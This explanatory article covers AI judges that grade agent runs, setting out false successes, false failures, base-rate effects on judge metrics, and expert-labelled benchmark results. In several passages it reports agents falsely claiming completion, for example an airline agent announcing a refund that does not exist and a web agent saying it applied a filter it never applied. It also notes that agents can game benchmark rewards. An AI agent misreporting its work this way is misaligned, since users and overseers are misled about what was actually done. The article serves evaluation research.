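# False successes and false failures: the errors of AI judges that grade agent task completion

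## How an AI judge grades an agent's run, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. For example, a user might ask an agent to search an online shop for the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. When the run ends, someone has to decide whether the agent completed the task. People can do this, but they are slow. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 runs. A checking program is quick, but programmers have to write a new one for almost every task. So developers increasingly use a second AI model, called the judge, which reads the record of the run and returns a verdict of success or failure.

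A judge can pass a run that failed, which is a false success, or fail a run that succeeded, which is a false failure. In one false success from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), the cereal agent put the right box in the cart but never paid for it, and the judge credited it with a purchase. Sun and colleagues describe likely false failures, in which the agent completed the task by a convoluted route. The two errors do different damage, and a judge's overall accuracy does not show which one it tends to make.

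### What the judge reads

The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or run. Lù and colleagues define a web agent's trajectory as a sequence that alternates between observations of the browser and the agent's reasoning and chosen action, ending with the final page. Each observation contains a screenshot and two text versions of the page: its code structure and its accessibility tree (the simplified outline that screen readers use). When an agent works without a browser, the run contains tool calls and their results instead of screenshots. The AI company Anthropic calls the same record a transcript or trace.

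Most runs end with a message to the user, which often contains a completion claim, the agent's statement that it has finished. These claims can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer about a $686 refund to their card when the database has no record of it.

Few judges see a whole run, which can last a hundred steps with a screenshot at each, and they differ in which parts they see. The evaluator in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gets the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, but no list of actions. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still follows that protocol, with 15 screenshots. WebJudge, the judge from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), gets the full list of actions and a handful of screenshots that a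 model has rated as relevant. It does not get the final answer, because hallucinated final answers had led the WebVoyager evaluator to pass failed runs. Sun and colleagues give their judges the last five screenshots plus the reasoning and action text of the steps. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) uses only text and cuts the agent's reasoning at each step to 400 characters.

These choices limit which faults a judge can catch. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows this with a judge that reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply. If a fault doesn't change the reply, the judge gets the same input as it would from a clean run, so no improvement in the model will let it tell the two apart.

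Some judges also get a rubric, a list of criteria that a successful run has to meet. In *MyPCBench* (2026), people write the rubric along with the task, and the judge runs once per criterion, each time with the complete action history and every screenshot. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write the rubric from the task alone. They separated writing the rubric from scoring the run because a model that did both at once tended to produce criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Their system then rates every screenshot against every criterion and examines the best-matching screenshots for each one.

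### How it returns a verdict

The simplest judges answer with one word. Others return a score, which a cut-off turns into a verdict. NNetNav, one of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested, rates a run from 1 to 5, with a cut-off at 4. The judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026) accepts runs that score at least 0.75. Several judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* return a probability of success, which becomes a pass at 0.5, and Advani's return true or false with a confidence. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) asks a yes-or-no question but uses the probability that the model assigns to each word instead of its written answer. With a rubric, someone must also decide how many criteria a run has to meet to pass. *MyPCBench* reports a weighted share of criteria met and, separately, the share of runs that meet all of them.

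A judge can grade an agent's process or its outcome, which Rosset and colleagues keep separate. Task completion concerns the outcome. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall earns full process credit because it has done its part, but the user still has no product.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers count a judge's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with correct answers, called reference labels. Some reference labels come from experts who read the run themselves. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. For coding agents, the labels usually come from software tests. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects, the project's own tests decide whether the agent's fix works. The third source is a check of the final state. In tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service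 tasks, a program compares the database at the end of the run with the one the task called for.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) uses all three and treats them as "reference standards, not ground truth". SWE-bench's tests are noisy, and degenerate agents can game tau-bench's rewards. Expert labels depend on the rules each team chooses. Sun and colleagues, for instance, count a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment. Another team might reasonably pass that run, and the same judge would then have a different error rate.

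### The four outcomes, in numbers

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 200 really succeed. The judge passes 80% of the successful runs and 10% of the failed ones.

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 160 correct passes | 40 false failures | 200 |
| Run failed | 80 false successes | 720 correct rejections | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

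The base rate is the share of runs that actually succeed, here 20%. Recall, also known as sensitivity or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-failure rate (FNR, for false-negative rate) is the share of successful runs that the judge fails, here 20%. The false-success rate (FPR, for false-positive rate) is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false-success rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of passed runs that actually succeeded, here 160 of 240, or 67%. A judge that passes only one failed run in ten can therefore still be wrong about a third of its passes, because failed runs outnumber successful ones four to one. Counting the judge's passes also gives the agent a success rate of 24% instead of 20%.

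Two summary figures combine the error rates. Youden's J, here 0.70, is recall minus the false-success rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge no better than chance. Balanced accuracy, here 85%, is the mean of recall and specificity, and always equals (J + 1) / 2.

Either error rate is easy to drive to zero on its own, so a developer has to report both. *Bounded Loops* (2026) makes this argument for automatic gates that decide whether an agent's work is done, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts bad work and one that accepts everything never rejects good work. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a Mistral model came close to rejecting everything. It scored runs from 0 to 100 for failure, and the scores flagged 97% of all runs, including all 64 successes, for a false-failure rate of 100%.

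A judge's operating point is its pair of error rates, which depends on the threshold, the prompt and the underlying model. Raising the threshold for a pass can only remove false successes and add false failures. Even at the same threshold, different judges can have very different error rates. On 292 web runs with expert labels, *To Jev or Not to Jev* found that a small decision model, Kev-4B, passed 88% of the successful runs with a precision of 65%. The general-purpose language models in the same test had a higher precision, 77–89%, but passed only 35–65% of the successful runs.

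### Names that mislead

The vocabulary in this field is a mess, and the same word can stand for opposite errors.

Much of the confusion comes from papers choosing different positive classes. With success as the positive class, the 80 bad passes in the table are false positives. Papers about catching failures often make failure the positive class, which makes the same 80 runs false negatives. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), the positive class is an unmet criterion, so a "false negative" is a false success on that criterion. The meaning of "recall" also depends on this choice. In Mohammadi's work, it is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. Sun and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting "success recall" and "fail recall", and the false-success rate is one minus the fail recall.

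Different denominators cause the other half of the confusion. Those 80 false successes are 10% of the runs that actually failed, 33% of the runs the judge passed and 8% of all runs, and papers report each of these percentages under similar names. *AeroEval* (2026), on AI-written drone missions, reports a false-accept rate of 25% in the usual sense, because its validator accepted 3 of the 12 missions that experts had rejected. But the validator accepted only six missions in total, so half of its acceptances were wrong. Rosset and colleagues disagreed with 8 of 30 runs that human annotators had passed and called the result a false-positive rate of 0.27, which is one minus the precision of the human labels. When Lù and colleagues write that 30% of trajectories are "erroneously marked as successful", they also mean 30% of the passed runs.

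*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports its "false-pass rate" as a share of all runs: 48 of 229 retail tasks, or 21%. That count leaves out six failed runs in which the agent never said it had finished. With those six included, the verifier passed 54 of the 137 failed runs, or 39%.

False failures have the same problem. *CUA-Universe* reports a "false-negative rate" of 5.2%, which is the share of the runs rejected by the judge that were actually good (25 of 480). Calculated the same way, the rate in the 1,000-run example is 5.3% (40 of 760), even though that judge marks one in five successful runs as failures.

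Advani and Sun and colleagues use "false success" to mean an agent's untrue claim that it completed the task. This is the agent's error, and the judge makes a false-success error of its own only if it accepts the claim.

### What judges are for, and which error hurts

On a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing agents, false successes inflate an agent's score and false failures lower it. When developers use a judge to filter runs for training data, false successes are more harmful because the next model learns from failed runs, while false failures mostly discard good examples. When the verdict serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, a false success can strengthen a failure and a false failure can slow learning. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* makes this argument about rewards but does not measure either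 effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) also warns that taking verdicts as ground truth can bias and destabilise training. When developers decide whether to release a new version, a false success can hide a defect. Li adds that the comparison between the old and new versions can come out wrong if the judge's error rates differ between them. OpenAI's developer guide recommends graded traces for benchmarking changes and spotting regressions.

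False successes are usually the greater worry, but Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found false failures more harmful in a preliminary study in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, where an agent could retry whenever the judge graded its attempt a failure. An agent that had to redo a task it had already completed nearly always broke it, while a false success only took away its chance to retry.

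### How researchers first checked the judges

The reputation of the 2024 web-agent judges rests mainly on raw agreement, the share of runs on which the judge and the reference label match. In the WebVoyager study, He and colleagues compared GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, with human labels on 300 tasks. Agreement rose from 75.3% with one screenshot to 85.3% with the full trajectory. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, reached 0.70, about the same as between human annotators. Pan and colleagues checked their judges against the hand-written test cases of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks. GPT-4V agreed with the test cases on 80.6% of runs. Later work sometimes cites this as their best result, but GPT-4 reached 82.1% using another model's captions of the screenshots. On Android tasks with human labels, their highest agreement was 92.9%. Agent-as-a-Judge, also from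 2024, reached about 90% agreement with human experts, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). These figures are not equally good evidence, because the agents being judged succeeded at different rates. The WebVoyager agent succeeded on more than half of its tasks, but the WebArena agent succeeded on only about 15%, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with WebArena's test cases about 85% of the time.

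## What the arithmetic of low success rates implies for metrics and scores

The base rate distorts the results of useful judges too. We can isolate the effect by keeping the example judge, which passes 80% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones, and changing only the agent.

| True successes in 1,000 runs | Correct passes | False successes | False failures | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Precision |
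|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 10 | 855 | 89.5% | 30% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 40 | 720 | 88% | 67% |
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 100 | 450 | 85% | 89% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but as the agent improves, the judge's accuracy falls and its precision triples. Accuracy falls because the judge is wrong about 20% of successful runs but only 10% of failed ones, and a better agent produces more successful runs. Precision rises because a better agent produces fewer failed runs for the judge to pass by mistake.

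With the 5% agent, a judge that failed every run without reading it would be right 95% of the time, more than five points better than the example judge. It would remain more accurate until the agent's success rate reached 11%, which is also where the example judge's precision reaches 50%. The two thresholds always coincide because, compared with failing everything, a judge gets one more verdict right for each correct pass and one more wrong for each false success. Its accuracy is therefore higher only if most of its passes are right.

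*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple judge, a single call to a Gemini model, on several sets of agent runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the judge had an accuracy of 73% and a precision of 68%. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, its accuracy was almost the same, 72%, but its precision was only 43%. The judge was no more lenient on ScienceBoard, where its false-success rate was 25%, compared with 28% on OSWorld. The published rates imply that the agent succeeded on about 44% of the OSWorld tasks and 24% of the ScienceBoard tasks. If the judge had kept its OSWorld error rates, its precision on ScienceBoard would still have been only about 46%. The lower success rate therefore explains most of the drop in precision, and lower recall explains the rest.

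Researchers who build a test set for judges often choose the proportion of successes in it. *CUARewardBench* (2025) draws on existing OSWorld runs, balances successes against failures, and leaves out tasks that no agent solved or that eight or more agent configurations solved. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues built a hard subset of 284 runs so that 70% were failures. The best judge's accuracy on that subset was 69.7%, about what a judge that always answers "fail" would get, so they call raw accuracy "a trap". Accuracy and precision on such sets depend partly on the chosen mix, so neither figure applies directly to a developer's own agent.

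### When a judge inflates a score and when it deflates it

The share of runs that a judge passes is the agent's judged success rate, q. It has two parts, the successful runs that the judge passes and the failed runs that it passes by mistake:

q = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

For the example judge, this gives 13.5% for the 5% agent, 24% for the 20% agent and 45% for the 50% agent. An agent that never succeeds would score 10%, and one that always succeeds would score 80%. The judge therefore overstates the success rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones, which also makes progress look smaller. If a developer quadrupled an agent's true success rate from 5% to 20%, the judged rate would less than double, from 13.5% to 24%.

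The score is exactly right when the judge makes as many false successes as false failures, because the two cancel out. Setting FPR × (1 − base rate) equal to FNR × base rate and solving for the base rate gives the crossing point:

crossing point = FPR / (FPR + FNR)

For the example judge this is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. The judge inflates the score of any agent below that success rate and deflates the score of any agent above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the same relation in a form that also gives the size of the error:

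q − base rate = (FPR + FNR) × (crossing point − base rate)

The paper's own example is a more lenient judge, with a false-success rate of 30% and a false-failure rate of 10%. Its false successes and false failures cancel out when the true success rate is 75%. On a benchmark where every agent succeeds less than 75% of the time, such a judge would inflate every score.

Many papers report precision and recall but neither error rate. Dividing recall by precision gives the judged success rate as a multiple of the true one, because recall is the number of correct passes divided by the number of real successes, and precision is the same number divided by all passes. The score is therefore inflated whenever recall is higher than precision. On ScienceBoard, the judge from *VeriCUA* had a recall of 60% and a precision of 43%, so it overstated the agent's success rate by 40%. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark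 of phone tasks, its recall was 70% and its precision 79%, so it understated the rate by 12%.

A strict judge can understate even a low success rate, because its crossing point is low. In the tests by Lù and colleagues, a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave all four agents a higher overall success rate than the experts did. But on WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks, it passed only about 6% of failed runs and failed 44% of successful ones, so its crossing point was near 11%. The agents succeeded on about 15% of those tasks, while the judge's figure was 13%.

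### What each metric leaves out

All the common metrics combine the same four counts, and each loses some of the information in them. The table applies these metrics to the example judge at the three base rates.

| Metric | Formula | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% | What it hides | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (raw agreement) | (correct passes + correct rejections) / all runs | 89.5% | 88% | 85% | Which error the judge makes, and how well an always-fail judge would do | Sun and colleagues in *OSReward*; Sun, Yu and colleagues; Rosset and colleagues |
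| Precision | correct passes / all passes | 30% | 67% | 89% | The successful runs that the judge failed | Lù and colleagues, as their main metric; Sun, Yu and colleagues |
| Recall | correct passes / all successful runs | 80% | 80% | 80% | Everything about failed runs | Lù and colleagues; Sun and colleagues in *OSReward*, for each class; Rosset and colleagues, as the FNR, next to the FPR |
| F1 | 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false successes + false failures) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.84 | Correct rejections, and which error the judge makes | Lù and colleagues; Sun, Yu and colleagues; Rosset and colleagues |
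| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Which error the judge makes, and how far the base rate moved the figure | Rosset and colleagues |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% | Which error the judge makes, and how many runs each error affects | Sun and colleagues in *OSReward*; Sun, Yu and colleagues |
| Youden's J | recall − FPR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | The same as balanced accuracy | Li, for each version of an agent |

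Two judges can have the same accuracy but opposite faults. On the hard subset of *OSReward*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were both 59.5% accurate. Claude passed 48% of the successful runs and rejected 65% of the failed ones, while Gemini passed 81% and rejected 50%.

Accuracy also misleads when most answers are right, since a judge can then score well by passing nearly everything. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had language models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but about 81% of those answers were correct, so passing every answer would have given an accuracy of about 81%. The researchers calculated that measuring GPT-5.5's success rate with this judge would take about four times as many human labels as having people grade a random sample.

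F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it ignores correct rejections and depends on which outcome counts as positive. With the 5% agent, the example judge has an F1 of 0.43 if success is the positive class and 0.94 if failure is. F1 also counts false successes and false failures the same. Reporting accuracy with F1 gives the total number of errors and the number of correct passes, but not the split between the two errors unless the paper also states the base rate. This matters for *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate graphical interfaces, because it uses consistency with human graders and F1 to compare an AI judge with a check of the final state on 500 tasks.

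Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a judge that always answers "fail" gets a kappa of zero. But kappa still depends on the base rate of success, so the example judge's kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.39 as successes become rare.

The accuracy of the verifier from Rosset and colleagues rose from 0.81 on their in-house test set to 0.88 on a second set labelled by outside annotators, while its kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.58 and its F1 from 0.81 to 0.65. The verifier did slightly worse on the second set, because its false-success rate rose from 1% to 8% while it still marked about three in ten successful runs as failures. Its accuracy rose anyway because, judging by the published rates, only about 17% of the runs in the second set were successes, compared with roughly 58% in-house, so false failures were rare. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have been about 83% accurate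 on the second set.

A low kappa can also make a grader look worse than it is. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audits a rule-based detector that flags whether an agent re-checked a tool's result. The arithmetic is the same as for an AI judge. The detector agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%, but its kappa was only 0.29. The reviewer had found real re-checking in six runs. The detector caught four of them and wrongly flagged 12 others, so only a quarter of its positive labels were right. A detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewer on 93% of runs.

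Those counts give a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 16%, for a J of 0.51. Kappa equals J at a base rate of 50%, so the same detector would have had a kappa of 0.51 on a balanced set. Some of the gap between 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.29 therefore comes from the rarity of re-checking. But the J of 0.51 is very uncertain, because its recall is based on six runs, and four out of six is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 22% to 96%. A low base rate makes even metrics that don't depend on it hard to estimate. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, 100 labelled runs contain about five successes, far too few to measure recall.

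The audit is also weak because the reviewer chose the runs and could see the automatic labels, which tends to raise agreement. When two other annotators labelled 40 random runs without seeing any labels, their kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was only 0.29. Re-checking seems hard for both people and the detector to recognise in a run.

### What a check of accepted runs can reveal

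Developers who use a judge to filter training data often have people check a sample of the runs it accepted. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated desktop runs for training and kept those in which the agent declared the task complete and a judge agreed. Annotators who couldn't see the judge's verdicts then labeled 100 runs sampled "after verification". They agreed with the judge on 87, which the paper reports as an accuracy of 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 92%.

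The phrase "after verification" leaves some doubt about which runs they sampled. The stated aim was to validate the runs the filter had admitted, so the sample probably contained only accepted runs. In that case the judge passed all 100, and 87% is its precision, which is the most useful number for the training set. At that precision, around 230 of the 1,777 runs in the final set would be failures, with a confidence interval of 140 to 370.

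We can learn very little about the judge from the audit's 87% precision. Suppose the judge's recall is 80%. Its false-success rate, the share of failed attempts that it passes, would be about 3% if the agent succeeded on 20% of its attempts, but about 48% if the agent succeeded on 80%. The audit result is therefore consistent with either a strict judge or a very lenient one. The audit also can't detect false failures, because it excludes the runs that the judge rejected.

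A developer who checks samples of both the passed and the rejected runs, as *CUA-Universe* did, and knows what share of runs the judge passed can estimate the true success rate and the judge's recall. With the 20% agent, the example judge passes 24% of all runs, and 67% of those passes are right, so correct passes make up 16% of all runs. Of the 76% that it rejects, 5.3% are really successes, which is another 4% of all runs. The true success rate is therefore 20%, and the recall is 16 / 20, or 80%.

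### Balanced accuracy or precision

Researchers disagree about which single number should decide between judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy, which ranks judges in the same order as J. They have in mind a developer who uses a judge to compare several models by how often each does something, such as completing a task or breaking a safety rule. Their argument follows from the formula for the judged success rate. If a judge has the same error rates on two agents, then

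difference in judged rates = J × difference in true rates

The example judge, with a J of 0.70, would show a true gap of ten points as seven. A judge with a J of zero would give every agent the same score, apart from chance variation. J also has the advantage of not changing with the share of successes in the test set or the choice of positive class. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that when researchers correct a judged rate for the judge's known errors, the variance of the result grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples the variance.

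Collot and colleagues give an example in which two judges grade 1,000 model responses, of which 83 (8.3%) break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), precision (41% against 32%) and F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but a judge that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of about 92%. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it preserves 61% of a true difference between models' violation rates, compared with 49% for Judge B.

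They also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. In each one, they found the judge that ranked the models best and checked whether each metric would have chosen it. Balanced accuracy chose the best judge in 75.2% of scenarios, accuracy in 67.5% and F1 in 61.7%.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size may not carry over to real judges. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than chance. Real judges vary much less. On the full *OSReward* set, all 27 models passed at least 73% of the successful runs and rejected at least 46% of the failed ones. The paper also gives the sample size for the same result as 200 responses per model in the main text but 2,000 in the appendix.

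A higher J doesn't always make two agents easier to tell apart either, because J ignores chance variation. In another example from the paper, with a base rate of 20%, one judge has a recall of 25% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and a second has a recall of 20% and no false positives. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, and therefore a higher J. Suppose each judge grades 1,000 runs from each of two agents, whose true success rates are 20% and 30%. The expected gap between the agents' scores is 2.25 points with the first judge, with a standard error of about 1.2. With the second judge it is 2.0 points, with a standard error of just under 1.0, which is slightly stronger evidence of a difference. The first judge does worse here because false successes, which are numerous at low base rates, add noise to a score as well as bias.

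Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main metric, with training data in mind, and treat recall and F1 as auxiliary measures. In rejection fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to imitate the runs that the judge passed, and precision is the share of those runs that actually succeeded.

Their results show how much the choice matters. Their test set contained 1,106 runs, about 295 of them successful. The counts and J values below follow from their published precision and recall. The first row is the benchmarks' own rule-based check, which they included for comparison.

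| Grader | Good runs passed | Failed runs passed | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 165 | 32 | 83.8% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o judge | 245 | 106 | 69.8% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 265 | 147 | 64.3% | 0.72 |
| NNetNav | 243 | 220 | 52.5% | 0.55 |

The rule-based check clearly has the best precision and NNetNav the worst. But the rule-based check has the lowest J, even though NNetNav passed almost seven times as many failed runs. Someone assembling training data would have good reason to prefer the rule-based check, which passed 165 good runs and only 32 bad ones, but someone comparing agents would worry more that it misses 44% of successes.

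Precision measures the share of successes a developer gets by keeping the passed runs, and J measures how much of the difference between agents remains in their scores. Collot and colleagues criticize precision for changing with the base rate, but this is useful for filtering data, because a training set drawn from a weak agent's runs contains more failures. With the example judge, failures would make up 70% of the training set if the agent succeeded 5% of the time, and 11% if it succeeded half the time.

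The trouble comes when someone carries a precision figure from one agent to another. Lù and colleagues found no AI judge with a precision above 70%, but that limit belongs partly to the agents, which succeeded on only about 27% of the runs. If the GPT-4o judge kept its error rates, its precision would be about 86% with an agent that succeeded half the time and 25% with one that succeeded 5% of the time. A developer who knows both error rates can work out the precision for any agent:

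precision = TPR × base rate / q

J also gives the false-success rate and the false-failure rate equal weight, so individual mistakes count unequally when an agent fails more often than it succeeds. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, one percentage point of false-success rate is 9.5 runs in every 1,000, while one point of false-failure rate is half a run. Ranking judges by J therefore counts one false failure as heavily as 19 false successes. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the ratio is four to one. For training data, most developers would want false successes to count more than false failures. Rosset and colleagues applied such a preference when they had an AI agent improve their verifier. The agent's goal was to raise kappa, and the system automatically undid any change that increased the false-success rate.

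A judge shrinks every difference between agents by a factor of J only if its error rates are the same for every agent, an assumption that Collot and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. Suppose two agents both succeed 20% of the time, and the judge passes 80% of each agent's successes but 10% of one agent's failures and 15% of the other's. It would report success rates of 24% and 28%, although the true rates are equal. For this reason, Li defines recall, false-success rate and J separately for each version of an agent, and points out that they can change even if the judge treats every version alike. For example, the judge's recall falls if a new version solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise.

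## Tests of judges against expert labels

Researchers have built three large sets of expert-labelled runs for testing judges, two for web agents and one that also covers desktop and phone agents.

### Web judges and the 70% limit

Lù and colleagues took 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, ranging from online shopping to office work in ServiceNow, a business software platform. They collected 1,302 runs from four agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. The Llama agent was not run on the visual tasks because Llama 3.3 cannot read images. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. On one agent's WebArena runs, a second annotator agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

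They then tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs. Three were versions of existing judges. The other nine had a simpler design: each made a single call to a model, giving it the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the final page as either text or a screenshot. None of the 12 reached 70% precision. GPT-4o with page text came closest, and no judge was best on all five benchmarks.

Several newer judges have passed 70%. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five, including its own SeekJudge-9B, a small open model that condenses each step of a run into a few lines of text and then consults one screenshot at a time for details. The table compares some of the old and new judges. The error rates and J were calculated from the published precision and recall.

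| Grader | Precision | Recall | False-success rate | False-failure rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 44% | 0.52 |
| NNetNav (2025) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% | 18% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o with page text (2025) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 17% | 0.70 |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 4% | 52% | 0.44 |
| CUAJudge, using GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% | 6% | 46% | 0.47 |
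| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% | 10% | 21% | 0.69 |

WebJudge and CUAJudge have better precision than the GPT-4o judge because they are much stricter, but they mark about half of the successful runs as failures. SeekJudge-9B loses much less recall, but its J is about the same as the 2025 GPT-4o judge's. The main difference is that SeekJudge-9B produces fewer false successes and more false failures. That may still be better for filtering training data, and the model is much cheaper to run.

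Frontier models from late 2026 also look strict on AgentRewardBench runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 292 of these runs, and these general-purpose models missed many successes. The published figures imply that the models passed at most about 9% of the failed runs. Some of the strictness may come from missing evidence, because the models had no screenshots and 92 of the runs came from VisualWebArena, whose tasks require looking at images.

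The cut-off between pass and fail also matters, because a judge can rank runs well and still set it in the wrong place. The paper measures ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random successful run a higher probability of success than a random failed one. Guessing would score 0.5, while Opus 5.5 scored 0.93 and GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 0.92.

Lù and colleagues also read the GPT-4o judge's mistakes. Many began with a mistake by the agent that the judge then repeated. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation. In a third run, the agent found a driving time but reported the task as impossible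 instead of giving the answer. The judge noted that the driving time was on the screen and passed the run.

The benchmarks' own rules make the opposite error, marking successes as failures. A WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and the rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park". An agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence fails. The rule-based check misses so many successes because of rules like this one.

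### Lenient and strict judges

*OSReward* is the broadest of the three tests. Sun and colleagues collected new runs because the labels on older ones often come from faulty checking programs. Annotators explored websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers that the team had stocked with everyday applications and files. They wrote about 1,500 tasks, of which about 800 passed a check by other annotators. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families then attempted these tasks. An automatic filter removed runs disrupted by outside problems, such as a website that blocked the agent.

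That left 1,128 runs. All three annotators agreed on 75% of them, and the senior reviewers labeled or discarded the rest. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

All 27 judges got the same prompt and same kind of input. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.5%. The sampling error is about one point, so these differences are too small to show which of the three is best. The judges differ much more clearly in the kind of mistake they make. The table lists them from most lenient to strictest and also shows the error rates on the hard subset. The error rates follow from the published recalls.

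| Judge | Accuracy, full set | False successes, full set | False failures, full set | False successes, hard subset | False failures, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
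| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |

On the full set, 23 of the 27 judges had a higher false-success rate than false-failure rate. The four exceptions were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Models from the same company can differ in which error rate is higher, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do.

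Sun and colleagues report that false successes outnumbered false failures by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. The published recalls of the 27 judges suggest a higher ratio, about 4.5 to one. The test set contains more failures than successes, but this explains only a small part of the imbalance between the two errors. On average, the judges passed 23% of the failed runs and failed 7% of the successful ones.

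The team had a strong model sort every mistake into one of six types, and people checked the result. In two thirds of all mistakes, the judge passed a run in which the agent had stopped short of the goal. This was the most common mistake for every judge and made up at least 48% of its errors. Judges also passed runs in which the agent had done the wrong thing but left a plausible record. In one spreadsheet task, the agent entered a sensible-looking formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero although the data it was meant to summarise were visibly not zero. In false failures, some judges penalised an unexpected route or a detour, and others failed runs whose final screen didn't clearly confirm the result.

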